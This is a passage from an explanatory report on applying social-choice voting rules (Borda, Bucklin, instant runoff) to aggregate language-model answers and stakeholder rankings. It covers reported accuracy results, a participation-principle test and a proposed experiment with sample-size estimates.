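The differences were larger for some individual models, but no rule was consistently better. On MMLU-Pro, Borda was the best rule for the small model Llama-3-8B, with 24.5 per cent against 22.2 per cent for counting first places. For GLM-4-9B, another small model, Borda was the worst rule, with 34.8 per cent against 36.4 per cent.

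The experiments also examined the answers ranked below the winner. Borda and ranked pairs were among the best methods at keeping wrong answers out of the top places, while counting first places was poor at this. That fits the choice of A in the example, but a bad answer in the experiments meant a factually wrong one, not one that harmed somebody.

*AgentCDM* (2025) later used a similar set of rules, including Bucklin and Borda, as baselines for a new way of combining agents' answers.

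### Ranked answers from a single model

A related method is to ask one model the same question several times and pick the most common answer. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had the model rank several possible answers in each of eight attempts. They combined the rankings by instant runoff, by the Borda count, or by a points system in which a first place is worth 1, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on. In the eleven-stakeholder example, this points system gives B 6.67 points and A 6.5. B also wins under Borda, but A comes much closer with this system because first places are worth more.

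The next table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions, which covered common sense, science, mathematics, facts, dates and scrambled words.

| Model | Most common single answer | Instant runoff | Borda | Points of 1, 1/2, 1/3 … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4 | 86.9% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 87.3% |

Ranked answers helped GPT-3.5 by about five points but GPT-4 by less than half a point. All three models tested are now old, so these gains may be weak evidence about current ones. Ranking did not consistently help when the model made only one attempt, which suggests that the improvement came from combining the rankings. Ties on the common-sense questions also fell, from 5.1 per cent with single answers to between 2.3 and 4.4 per cent with ranked ones.

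Accuracy is a sensible measure in these experiments because the votes are attempts to find a correct answer. Disagreements are mostly errors, so outvoting an unusual answer usually removes a mistake. But when six of the eleven stakeholders rank A last, they are expressing a preference, not making a mistake that the other five can correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose a benchmark that would measure how well a decision represents the voters' preferences.

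### Counting violations of principles

Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often violations of a principle occur in tests, which doesn't require knowing a right answer. Social choice theorists usually try to prove whether a rule can ever violate a principle, but AI systems are too complex and unpredictable for such proofs.

One principle is *participation*, which requires that stating a preference never gives a stakeholder a worse result than staying silent. A tester can check it as follows:

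1. Run the system with everyone's rankings and record the output.
2. Leave out one stakeholder's ranking and run it again.
3. Record a violation if that stakeholder prefers the second output.
4. Repeat for every stakeholder and every request, and divide the number of violations by the number of checks.

The eleven stakeholders' profile produces no violations under the lexicographic, Bucklin or Borda rules, but Bucklin can violate the principle in other cases. Suppose three people rank three outputs in the order A, C, B and two rank them B, C, A. A wins with three of the five first places. If a sixth person joins and ranks them B, A, C, A no longer has a majority of first places. The rule then adds second places, and C wins with five supporters to A's four. By taking part, the sixth person changes the winner from their second choice to their last. The test would record one violation in six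 checks.

This can't happen under the lexicographic rule or the Borda count. A new ranking always adds more to an output it places higher than to one it places lower, so it can't help the lower output overtake the higher one.

A system can have a low violation rate without using stakeholders' rankings at all. If it always returns the same output, its rate is zero. If it picks outputs at random, each stakeholder will prefer the second output about half the time, not counting ties, so its rate will be near 50 per cent. A tester therefore has to run a randomized system several times per case and compare the results with those of a version that ignores the stakeholders.

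Bachmann and colleagues suggest similar counts for other principles. For example, a tester could sample alternative outputs and count how often a majority, or everyone, prefers the alternative to the system's output. This works only if the sample contains good alternatives, so they suggest letting stakeholders propose some. Zero violations may be impossible when majority preferences form a cycle, so a fair test should compare the system with the best result available.

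Dong and colleagues did something similar on CoVal when they counted the failures of rules that exclude unacceptable outputs. Counting violations seems most useful for finding faults. It can't show which principles matter, because a rule that protects minorities is meant to violate majority rule in some cases.

### A test that could compare the rules

To compare the lexicographic and Bucklin rules fairly, researchers should apply them to the same rankings of the same outputs by the same people. Studies of elections already do this. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), for example, runs Bucklin, Borda and two other methods on the same ballots. For AI outputs, a test could work like this:

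1. Choose requests whose answers affect a whole group, and recruit people with a stake in them.
2. Generate the outputs once, merge near-copies, and show them to each person in random order.
3. Have everyone rank all the outputs and flag any they find unacceptable. Allow ties, and provide a separate answer for people who can't decide.
4. Select a winner under each rule, treating ties in the same way throughout, and add a randomly chosen output for comparison.
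5. Report how many people get each rank, the lowest rank anyone gets, the number of flags and the violations of principles chosen in advance.
6. Where the rules disagree, assign each group at random to one of the winners. Explain how the rule chose it, and ask each member whether they accept it as the group's decision.

The last step is needed because the rankings alone can't show which rule is better. Asking people which winner they prefer wouldn't help either, because they have already ranked both and their answers would repeat the pairwise majority vote. Their rankings don't show whether they will accept the result. Someone who ranked C third might accept it after learning that nine of the eleven people ranked it in their top two, or might still refuse.

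Asking people for only their top choices saves them time. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) tested voting rules on such partial rankings in 112,000 simulated elections. When voters ranked at least half the candidates, the Bucklin rule always found the winner it would have picked from full rankings, but with fewer ranks it did worse than the other methods. The Borda count needs the whole ranking, so a comparison that collected only the top half would put it at a disadvantage.

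Group size also matters, so results from groups of five may not apply to groups of eleven or a hundred. When five people rank four outputs, the Bucklin rule never requires counting beyond second places, just as with eleven people, but the lexicographic rule would often need its tie-break. If first choices were random, two outputs would tie for the most first choices in 35 per cent of groups of five.

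The first five steps could begin with the CoVal rankings and those from the three main sets of Habermas Machine groups, which completed 1,047 rounds and ranked statements twice per round. Anyone could apply the rules to these rankings to see how often the winners differ. The Habermas Machine rankings probably understate the differences, though, because each statement had already won a simulated election under Schulze's method.

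The acceptance test needs new participants. To distinguish an acceptance rate of 80 per cent from one of 70 per cent by the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 290 independent answers for each rule. Members of a group influence each other's results, so it is safest to count each group once, for example by whether all its members accept the output. With groups of five, comparing two rules would require about 2,900 people, roughly half as many as Tessler and colleagues recruited. The total would be higher if the rules often agreed, because only groups for which the rules pick different winners can take part in the last step.
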